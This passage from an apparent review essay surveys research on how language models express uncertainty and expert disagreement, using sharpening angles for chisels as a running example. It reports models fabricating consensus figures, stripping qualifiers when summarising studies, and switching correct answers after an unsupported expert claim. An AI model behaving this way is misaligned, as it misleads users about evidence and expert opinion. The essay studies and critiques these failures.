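If the pattern held for craft advice, uncommon methods, such as a 20-degree edge for very fine paring, would disappear first. How uncommon a method is doesn't show whether it is a specialist's best trick or a beginner's mistake, so checking requires someone who knows the craft.

### Balanced answers, one-sided judgements

Models can acknowledge that a question is a matter of taste when they answer it but overlook this when they judge other people's answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, from moral dilemmas to unsolved scientific problems. 100 of the questions concerned food, the arts, the home, travel and hobbies, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

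The models were fairly neutral when they answered such questions themselves, but they were much more likely to favour one side when they compared two short opposing arguments, although the prompt allowed a tie. They also took sides when they scored each argument separately from 0 to 10 and when they took part in debates.

The neutral answers depended on the prompt, which offered "debatable" as an option. In an early trial without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. Someone who just asks a chatbot whether live music is better may therefore get a less balanced answer than the main result suggests.

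The one-sided judgements may not reveal fixed tastes, either. The judges responded to the quality of the reasoning and presentation, and one argument can be better written than the other even if both positions are equally defensible. Radharapu and colleagues limited the arguments to 100 words and switched their order in half the cases. This reduces the influence of length and position, but not of quality. When they replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores.

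This still matters for training because developers use models as judges in preference tuning. If a judge reliably favours the case for live music, tuning can amplify that preference. The tuned model could then give a narrower range of answers to a question that the judge would rate as debatable if prompted directly.

A neutrality score doesn't measure calibration, however, because a model that called every question debatable would score perfectly without showing how opinion divides. A language model wrote the taste questions and the researchers selected them. The questions have no human votes attached, so nobody knows whether people split 50–50 or 90–10 over live music. If the split were 90–10, an even-handed answer would misrepresent opinion.

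### The missing test for crafts

There seems to be no published test of a model's calibration against a recorded panel of practitioners in cooking, woodworking, coffee, photography, music or prose style. The fan fiction study comes close for writing, but it compares stories, and nobody asked the writers for advice or the models for their confidence. For photography and music, researchers first need to work out how to build a record of varied human responses to images and sound, which Wu and Bodhwani list among the open questions in their survey.

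Models gave a narrower range of answers than people in economic forecasting, a study of the future of pathology, book reviews and fiction, so their craft advice is probably narrower too. How much narrower is much harder to predict, since the gap was far larger for simulated forecasters than for simulated finance chiefs. Asking several chatbots is also unlikely to replace asking several cooks, since the models probably learned from many of the same recipes.

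Some models matched the most common answer of a panel of doctors about as often as a typical member did. It is less clear whether a model would do the same with a panel of craftspeople. Breast cancer specialists argue largely from published trials, which can be included in a model's training data. A furniture maker's reasons may come from years of experience that nobody wrote down, while beginners' guides are common online. But woodworkers also argue about sharpening at great length online, so the training data may include more of that dispute than of many medical ones.

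Missing details probably matter more in crafts than in the economics panel. The economists all vote on the same carefully worded proposition, whereas someone who asks "What angle should I use?" leaves out the job, the steel and their own skill. Supplying those details may therefore resolve a larger share of the disagreement in crafts, though no one has measured this. If it does, a good clarifying question would be more valuable than the economics results suggest.

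Researchers could run a basic test fairly cheaply by asking twenty practitioners the same fifty questions twice, a few weeks apart, and having them note what kind of learner and result they had in mind. The repeated answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency, and the notes would show how much depends on the circumstances. The researchers could then run each model several times on the same questions, with and without those circumstances, and compare its stated confidence with the remaining disagreement. For questions that can be tested directly, such as which chisel edge lasts longest, they could also sharpen some chisels and check the practitioners' answers.

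## How answers express disagreement and how readers take them

A model with accurate information about how woodworkers disagree over chisel angles would still have to express that disagreement. The usual way is to hedge, with words such as "may", "probably" or "some experts think". But a hedge can mean that the model lacks the information, that experts disagree, or that the answer depends on something the asker hasn't mentioned. The table shows a short answer about chisels for each meaning, and one that states outright how the twenty invented woodworkers are divided.

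| Message | Answer |
|---|---|
| I don't know | "I'm not sure which angle suits a bench chisel. My best guess is 25 degrees." |
| Experts disagree | "Woodworkers disagree about this. Some use 25 degrees, and others use 30 or 35." |
| It depends on your case | "Use 25 degrees for paring and 30 for chopping mortises." |
| Experts divide in known shares | "About half of experienced woodworkers use 25 degrees, 30% use 30 and 20% use 35." |

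If a model answers that "25 degrees may be a good choice" for a chisel's sharpening angle, the reader can't tell why the answer is uncertain or what to do next. If the model doesn't know, the reader should find a better source. If experts disagree, a better source will only add one more opinion. If the angle depends on the job, the reader just has to say what the chisel is for.

The answer with percentages describes disagreement, but it states the shares confidently. A model could assign a 95% probability to those shares being roughly right and still give only a 50% chance that the next woodworker will say 25 degrees.

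### What readers infer from the wording

Readers usually see only a model's words, and they are poor at judging from them whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

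When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 59 to 60%, where 50% is chance, compared with 75 to 78% for the models' internal confidence. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models had low confidence on, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But that doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

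In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with the certainty expressed. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Readers were least confident when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

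Describing disagreement can make an answer longer, as when it explains three chisel angles instead of recommending one. The extra length might make readers more confident even as the content gives them reasons for doubt. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this, because all their questions had one right answer.

They did simulate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. In those ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But readers didn't choose better answers themselves. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't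 know which alternative is better, though on a contested question the model could at least name the alternatives.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The results on length and wording are mainly about readers, so they may still apply to newer models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models changed people's beliefs more when their answers were more confident.

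### "Might" and "the study suggests"

The kind of hedge matters too. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate research conclusions written in different forms. One form was what linguists call a generic, a general claim that doesn't specify how many people or drugs it covers, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Other versions used the past tense, or a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

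Hedging made conclusions seem less general, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less credible, by 0.14 points. Stating them in the past tense also made them seem less general, but slightly more credible. A writer can therefore limit a claim without necessarily losing the reader's trust.

The researchers also asked participants and ChatGPT-5 which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain form. Many disliked "might", and one said nobody needs a study to say something might work. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain form 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use.

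These preferences are about research claims, so they don't show how well people understand a chatbot's advice. Still, they suggest that a hedge works better if it includes the source of the uncertainty. "Half of woodworkers use 25 degrees" shows that the uncertainty comes from differences among woodworkers, which readers couldn't tell from "25 degrees might work."

Experts also read generic claims more narrowly than laypeople do. Psychologists' ratings of how widely the claims applied were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. Similarly, an experienced woodworker who reads "sharpen chisels at 25 degrees" may remember the exceptions, while a beginner may apply the rule to every chisel.

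### Measuring and correcting confidence in words

To correct a model's wording, researchers first have to turn it into a number, but "probably" suggests 60% to one reader and 80% to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a sentence's confidence as a range of likely readings instead of a single percentage. Three small language models stand in for readers. Each scores the sentence three times from 0 to 100, and the researchers fit a curve to the nine scores. The curve's average shows how confident the sentence sounds, and its width shows how much the readings differ. On a separate set of sentences, the three models ranked the sentences by confidence in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.85.

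The next step is to correct the average. If μ is the confidence that readers perceive, the corrected value is

μ′ = σ(w × ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The researchers choose w and b by comparing earlier answers with an answer key. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, for example, a sentence that sounds 90% sure should sound about 65% sure.

The system then searches a list of hedging phrases for those whose usual readings come closest to the target. To build the list, the researchers had the same three models score each phrase in up to twenty sentences. Another language model then rewrites the original answer, using the chosen phrases as a guide.

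The method can also start from other signals, and it worked best with agreement among 20 sampled answers. In that form, it reduced calibration error by 45 to 59% on three sets of questions and did better than telling a model to hedge when unsure. But the models that scored the phrases also scored the rewritten answers, so some of the improvement may reflect tendencies those models share. A test with human readers would be more convincing.

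On contested questions, the method could make disagreement look like ignorance. If 20 samples split the way the twenty woodworkers did, the system keeps only the answer of 25 degrees and gives it a confidence of 50%, before any correction. It might then write "25 degrees is possibly the right angle", which sounds like a guess and leaves out the other two angles.

A single confidence score also can't show what a sentence expresses confidence about. Yeh and colleagues instruct their scoring models to give a high score to a sentence that firmly points out a lack of information, but a low one to an ordinary refusal to answer. By that standard, "woodworkers are divided on this" and "25 degrees is correct" should both score as highly confident, although they would leave a reader with very different beliefs.

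### How summaries lose their qualifiers

When a model summarises research, it can remove uncertainty that the researchers stated. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about particular people or amounts into unquantified generalisations, the past tense into the present, or descriptions into recommendations.

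One original text reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. Llama 3.3 70B left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

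Summaries of medical abstracts by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek contained broad conclusions more often than the abstracts themselves. The difference was 45 to 60 percentage points for GPT-4o, 56 to 73 for Llama and 26 to 67 for DeepSeek, depending on the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. For 100 full articles that medical experts had also summarized, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

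These rates include some mild changes. In one published example, "was associated with" became "is associated with", which few readers would find misleading. The researchers also used the original text as the standard, so they didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

In a closely related test, Belem and colleagues checked whether newer models change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. They asked the models to paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports and to rewrite scientific findings as if for The New York Times. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with the new version without being told which was which. The table shows the percentage of claims that became stronger or weaker.

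| | News: stronger | News: weaker | Radiology: stronger | Radiology: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Models still changed the certainty of scientific claims, but not all in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened claims in news stories about twice as often as it strengthened them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the reverse. People writing news stories changed the certainty of 23.9% of findings, though they worked under different conditions.

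People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the percentages are approximate. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average judgement better than a typical participant did.

The two studies' results conflict on whether a temperature of zero helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at that setting, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. In the study by Belem and colleagues, adding instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the number of changed claims, but about 40% still changed.

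Repeated rewriting can make overstatement more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A claim that passes from a paper to a press release, a web page and then a chatbot may go through a similar series of rewrites.

Some qualifiers disappear before a chatbot reads the text. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections, so a chatbot that can read only the abstract would start from the stronger claims. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after language models came into wide use. This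 fits the theory that models remove hedging words but doesn't prove it.

### From a divided literature to one recommendation

Lost qualifiers matter most when they explain why sources disagree. In the dispute over how long an edge lasts, the case for 28 degrees came from plane irons, while the warning that edges crumble at 30 degrees or lower concerned A2 steel. Both claims can be true, but without the tool and the steel they become "28 degrees is best" and "28 degrees is too weak". A model that has to write one paragraph may then pick whichever claim is more common in its sources and present it as advice.

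This is an inference from the research on summaries, which mostly dealt with one text at a time. The evidence for the final step, from description to recommendation, is weak. In 1,600 summaries by older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted 40 that turned a description into a recommendation and 58 that did the opposite. But someone who asks a chatbot which angle to use is asking for a recommendation, so the model will usually give one.

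### Hedging where experts agree

A model can also express too much doubt. Suppose nineteen of twenty woodworkers agree that a dull chisel is more dangerous than a sharp one, and a model answers that "experts are divided". A reader who takes this to mean an even split will think 50% agree, when 95% do. The total variation distance between the believed and actual shares is 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 for forecast A, which put 90% on 25 degrees when only half the panel chose it. By this measure, exaggerating disagreement can be as serious an error as overconfidence.

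Hedging every answer is also unhelpful, even though it can improve calibration. If a model is right 60% of the time and its readers expect 80%, adding "I'm not sure" to every answer might lower their expectation to 60%. Their expectation would then be accurate on average, but they still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. A phrase that appears in every answer can only be performed hesitancy. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on hedging hasn't distinguished such hesitancy from a genuine sign of uncertainty.

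Ideally, a model would respond to real gaps in its information and ignore empty warnings. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to 500 medical questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 answered 82 to 84% of the questions correctly, and its reported confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy.

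The researchers treat it as a failure when a model's confidence doesn't respond to uncertainty. But they added the warnings without changing the medical details or the options, so the questions didn't get harder. A model that became much less confident because of the warnings would have been hedging needlessly.

In another test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose wrong options with high confidence, which is a real failure. However, the question was as complete as before, so the accurate reply would have been "none of these". The test therefore rewarded models for giving the wrong reason for their doubt. The same confusion about reasons makes ordinary hedges hard to interpret.

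### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules on these points. In its February 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Where there are several perspectives, it asks models to describe the significant ones fairly, explain how much support each has, and give each attention in proportion to that support.

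In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to admit when it doesn't know something. On contested political and social questions, Claude should offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

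OpenAI's ranking doesn't help much with the chisel question, since 25, 30 and 35 degrees are all reasonable. OpenAI's rule about levels of support is more useful and would lead to an answer like the one with percentages. But following it requires reliable information about expert opinion, which models may lack. In the study of spine surgeons, GPT-5.2 reported 92% agreement on a detail the researchers had made up. An invented percentage would mislead readers more than "I don't know how woodworkers divide on this".

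### Recommending an angle or showing the division

A plain recommendation makes sense when the options are all good and a mistake is easy to fix. Someone who dislikes a 25-degree edge on a blade can regrind it the same afternoon. A long survey of opinion may impress readers more than it informs them, and a beginner may have no way to weigh three schools of thought. Similarly, readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues recognised doubtful answers but did not find better ones.

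The argument for mentioning expert disagreement is that readers are unlikely to learn of it otherwise. A beginner may take a plain recommendation as a general rule, and a second chatbot will often give the same answer. This matters much more for a patient choosing between cancer treatments than for someone choosing how to sharpen a chisel. If half the specialists would choose a different treatment, the patient has a good reason to get a second opinion but won't learn that from a plain recommendation.

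For most everyday questions, an answer can recommend one option and report the disagreement in a few words. When asked how to sharpen a chisel, for example, it could say: "Use 25 degrees, as about half of experienced woodworkers do. Most of the others prefer 30, especially for chopping mortises." A beginner then has an angle to use, and anyone who chops mortises has a reason to consider 30. When the stakes are high, the answer should start with the disagreement, describe it in more detail, and give each side's reasons. Experiments on readers have mostly used questions with one right answer, so it is still unclear whether answers like these would help readers make better decisions.

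## Ways to make answers reflect the spread of expert opinion

A model needs information about how experienced woodworkers differ to report that half of them sharpen chisels at 25 degrees. It also needs information about what the chisel is for if it is to recommend an angle. Researchers have tried four ways to fill such gaps: getting details from the user, prompting for several answers at once, training the model to cover more views, and including real expert opinions in its input. Each method suits a different cause of disagreement, so one that works well in one case may do nothing in another.

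### Asking about the user's case

If experts disagree because a question leaves something out, a model can ask for the missing detail. In the example of mortising and paring, one clarifying question removed almost two-fifths of the disagreement. However, models rarely ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the 575 ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but the models almost always answered when given only the question. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

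These models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they weren't necessarily reliable at identifying when to ask for clarification. A model that asked whenever it labeled a question ambiguous would bother many people unnecessarily. Ambiguity detection is still weak in newer work, as Nahum and colleagues showed.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, a 2025 comparison of people and language models, found that people also seldom ask for clarification when wording is ambiguous, and that speakers mostly seem to leave it ambiguous on purpose to save effort. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they were right. A chatbot could do the same by recommending a sharpening angle of 25 degrees and then asking whether the chisel is for mortises.

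Clarifying questions can make advice fit better, but they can also make people less careful with it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's advice. The researchers had prepared all the advice beforehand. One of the three answers met every requirement in the person's instructions, and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be in place within a week.

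| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Confidence in using the answer (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and flawed answers by similar amounts. The gap between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. They were also more satisfied with the assistant, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would miss the problem.

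Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the advice matched preferences that people had just stated, whereas in the group without questions the researchers chose between the possible preferences at random. But people were also more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, accepting 60% of answers with such errors, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. If a chatbot asks someone whether a chisel is for paring or mortising, they may therefore be less likely to notice that the advice requires a grinder they have already said they don't own.

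A conditional answer, such as "Use 25 degrees for paring and 30 for mortising," avoids the extra exchange. It also shows the reader what the advice depends on, which might make a mistake easier to spot, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. But conditional answers can get long. If the advice depends on three details with two possibilities each, a full answer has to cover eight cases, while a chatbot could ask three short questions. Conditional answers therefore work best when only one or two details matter and the reader knows them. A beginner who doesn't know what steel his chisel is made of won't get much from advice that depends on it, or from a question about it.

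### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose making tuned models less repetitive through verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. With their ready-made prompt, the user tells the model to write five responses, sampled at random from the full distribution of possible responses, and give each a numerical probability. For the chisel, someone could write, "Suggest five sharpening angles for a bench chisel, sampled from the full range of possible answers, and give the probability of each."

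The reasoning is that a tuned model tends to give the most typical response to a prompt. If the prompt requests one joke about coffee, that response is a well-worn joke. If it requests five, the response is a typical list that doesn't show which jokes are common. If it requests five with probabilities, the response describes a distribution, which can come close to the one the model learned in pretraining.

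In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct prompting. It recovered about two-thirds of the variety that models had before tuning, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Requesting too many responses in one prompt lowered their quality, so Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting large requests across several prompts.

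Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers, rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain prompt that asked for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o listed up to 50 answers, it covered 89.8% of the valid ones with the plain prompt but 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 89.8% instead of 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the probabilities may help more when the possible answers are hard to enumerate.

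For calibration, the accuracy of the probabilities matters more than the variety of the answers. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and averaged its stated probabilities over ten trials. The averages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12, while direct prompting kept producing states such as California and Texas. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports a further check on countries and programming languages that also used frequencies in text. A model could pass these tests and still be wrong about the spread of opinion among woodworkers, because how often an answer appears in text may not match how many experts hold it.

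*BehaviorBench* (2026) makes a more relevant comparison, between models' answers and people's, on nine tasks from behavioural science. The researchers prompted each model repeatedly to answer as different individuals and counted the results. They also asked it once for the percentages in the whole population. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated the percentages. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a similar result for opinion surveys, where the distributions models stated in words were closer to people's answers than the models' internal probabilities were.

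*BehaviorBench* uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how close a model's distribution of answers is to people's. This distance depends on how much probability has to move to make the two match, and how far. If 50% of woodworkers choose 25 degrees, 30% choose 30 and 20% choose 35, a model that shifts 10 percentage points from 25 to 30 degrees is off by 0.5 degrees. A model that shifts them from 25 to 35 is off by 1 degree. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases because it ignores how far apart the answers are.

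These results favour asking "What percentage of experienced woodworkers use each angle?" over running the same question many times, but they don't show that the percentages would be accurate. The wording also matters, because if a prompt asks only for "the probability of each", the number could mean how likely the model is to give that answer, how common it is among woodworkers, or how likely it is to be good advice.

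### Training for coverage

Developers can train a model to include several views so that users don't have to ask for them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with small open models. The data come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

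Training had two stages. The models first learned to imitate 16,000 example answers written by a larger model, Qwen3 14B, each with a list of perspectives and a readable summary. Then, for each of 12,000 further situations, a model wrote a batch of answers, and training made the answers that scored above the batch's average more likely. The score was roughly

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

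Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches, uniqueness is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and format adds up to 0.2 for a tidy layout. An embedding model judges the matches, and each perspective in the answer can match only one reference. (In practice, the coverage and uniqueness rewards rise in steps.)

If the references for the chisel question are 25, 30 and 35 degrees, an answer that lists "25", "30" and "about 30" has coverage and uniqueness of two-thirds each, so it scores 1.2 before format is counted. Listing 25, 30 and 35 scores 1.8. The uniqueness reward also kept answers from growing. Without it, they kept getting longer during training because longer answers could match more references.

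The table compares GPT-5.4 with Qwen3 8B before and after training. GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3 8B were explicitly prompted to give several perspectives, but the trained model wasn't.

| | Researchers' own test (0–100) | Adapted OvertonBench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on a test built from the same collection as its training data, but not on OvertonBench, which uses questions from elsewhere. Training did raise its OvertonBench score by 0.09, so some of what it learned carried over to questions from outside that collection. A small model that comes close to GPT-5.4 without a special prompt would be useful, since few people think to ask for several perspectives.

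The larger doubt is whether people hold those perspectives. In the original OvertonBench, the people who held a view judged whether an answer represented it, but here Gemini 2.5 Flash did. On the researchers' own test, another model checked whether answers expressed the reference perspectives, and GPT-5.4 rated qualities such as clarity and depth. The researchers report that human checks supported GPT-5.4's ratings, and people had reviewed the original perspectives. But if language models tend to overlook the same group's view, that view could be missing from the references and the example answers, and the judging models could rate an answer as complete without it.

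The method also gives the same reward for covering a view whether 60% of people hold it or 2%, so training for coverage alone can't teach a model to report that woodworkers are split 50%, 30% and 20% among three views.

### Giving the model real expert opinions

Retrieval lets a model read expert opinion instead of guessing at it. The system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. This approach is promising because the simulated finance chiefs' answers tracked the real ones much better once the prompt included the executives' past answers. Consulting several chatbots wouldn't have the same effect, because their answers are too alike to replace a panel of experts.

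But a model also has to use expert opinions well. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how models respond when another source contradicts them. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it in the next prompt that another assistant, a specialist in the field, had given the opposite answer, without offering any reasons. The model then answered again.

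The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The four newer models, at the bottom, answered about 250 questions each and had slightly different prompts.

| | Answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,984 | 395 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,986 | 292 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,989 | 255 | 210 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,980 | 198 | 160 |
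| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,987 | 182 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 250 | 28 | 6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 250 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 226 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 249 | 3 | 4 |

Eight of the nine models lost more right answers than they gained, but the counts for the newer models are small. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Gemini 3.6 Flash's nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 changed only seven answers, too few to show whether disagreement helps or harms it.

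Most of the losses follow from how often the models were right to begin with. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, h the share of right answers that the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

With a = 0.9, a model starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of 100. If it changes a tenth of the right answers, it loses nine, so it has to correct nine of the ten wrong ones to break even. GPT-5.6-terra changed 22.2% of its wrong answers and 12.6% of its right ones, a difference far too small to make up for the losses.

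The specialist in the experiment always contradicted the model, so when a model started out about 90% right, the specialist was wrong about nine times in ten. That is a harsh test of listening to experts, since a real panel would presumably do much better. The questions also had known answers, because Tang and Lin left out those labelled "maybe" or "neutral". Their results show that a bare claim of expertise can mislead a model, but not what happens when a model reads the opinions of twenty real woodworkers.

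These results suggest how to present a specialist's opinion to a model. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, the share of answers Claude Sonnet 4 changed fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. In another test, the prompt told three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 171 to 76, while changes from wrong to right rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

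On a contested question, the system should retrieve many opinions, count them, and tell the model to report how they divide. A model that recommends a 25-degree sharpening angle, then switches to 30 after reading one expert who prefers it, is no better calibrated, because it still gives a single answer. The count will depend on who writes about the subject. Forum posts, for example, overrepresent people who enjoy debating it.

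Retrieval can also make models less likely to ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie found that adding relevant Wikipedia passages made answers more accurate but made models even less likely to ask what the user meant. A system that retrieves woodworkers' opinions on chisels may therefore need an explicit instruction to ask what the user needs the chisel for.

### The four methods on the chisel question

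Suppose someone asks, "What angle should I sharpen my chisel at?" The table shows an invented answer from each method when it works well.

| Method | Possible answer | Cause of disagreement it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Question or conditional answer | "25 degrees for paring, 30 for mortising." | Missing circumstances |
| Verbalized sampling | "25 degrees (50%), 30 (30%), 35 (20%)." | Taste and unsettled evidence, if the model already knows the range |
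| Training for coverage | "Some prefer 25 for sharpness, others 30 as a compromise, and others 35 for durability." | Taste and unsettled evidence, with reasons but no shares |
| Retrieval | "Of twenty woodworkers in this survey, ten use 25, six use 30 and four use 35." | The model's ignorance, including ignorance of how experts divide |

Verbalized sampling and coverage training can bring out views already represented in the model, but only the user or retrieved documents can add information it lacks, such as the angle at which a particular factory grinds its chisels. If someone asks for that angle, verbalized sampling may produce three guesses with percentages, which a reader could mistake for a dispute among experts.

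None of the methods can settle whether a steeper edge lasts longer, but a model with retrieval can at least find the existing trials and report which tools and steels they used. When the answer depends on taste, a clarifying question about the preference itself can help, such as whether the person would mind keeping several chisels at different angles.

If a survey of woodworkers existed, an AI could probably give the most useful answer by looking it up and reporting the votes separately for paring and mortising, with a recommended angle for each and the main alternative. Without a survey, the safest choice for a question like this is to say how the angle depends on the job, because the reader can judge that against their own job without trusting an invented percentage.

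### Positions that nobody holds

A model asked for a range of answers may include positions nobody holds. The twenty invented woodworkers use three angles, so a model asked for five must add at least two that none of them chose. Some of the added angles may be real minority views, such as 20 degrees for very fine paring, but others may only look plausible.

Another version of the verbalized sampling prompt increases this risk. It limits the model to responses with a probability below 10%, to make them more unusual. This is a sensible way to avoid clichés in a story about a bear. But on the chisel question, each of the panel's three angles has at least 20% of the votes, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would recommend only angles that nobody on the panel uses.

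Coverage training doesn't penalise invented positions either. If an answer lists 25, 30 and 35 degrees and then adds an invented 60, it still covers every reference and all its angles are distinct, so its reward stays at 1.8. When some of the listed views are duplicates, adding an invented one even raises the uniqueness score. Adding a validity score to the reward would correct this.

There seems to be no direct test of how often asking a model for a range of answers leads it to invent expert positions. The nearest evidence comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who reworded a plain request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The responses became more varied by embedding measures, and the most common idea became less common. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance, while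 the share of responses that fitted no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39 and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Such responses may still be good poetry, but a similar rise would be more worrying in practical advice, where a chisel angle that no woodworker would recognise is probably wrong.

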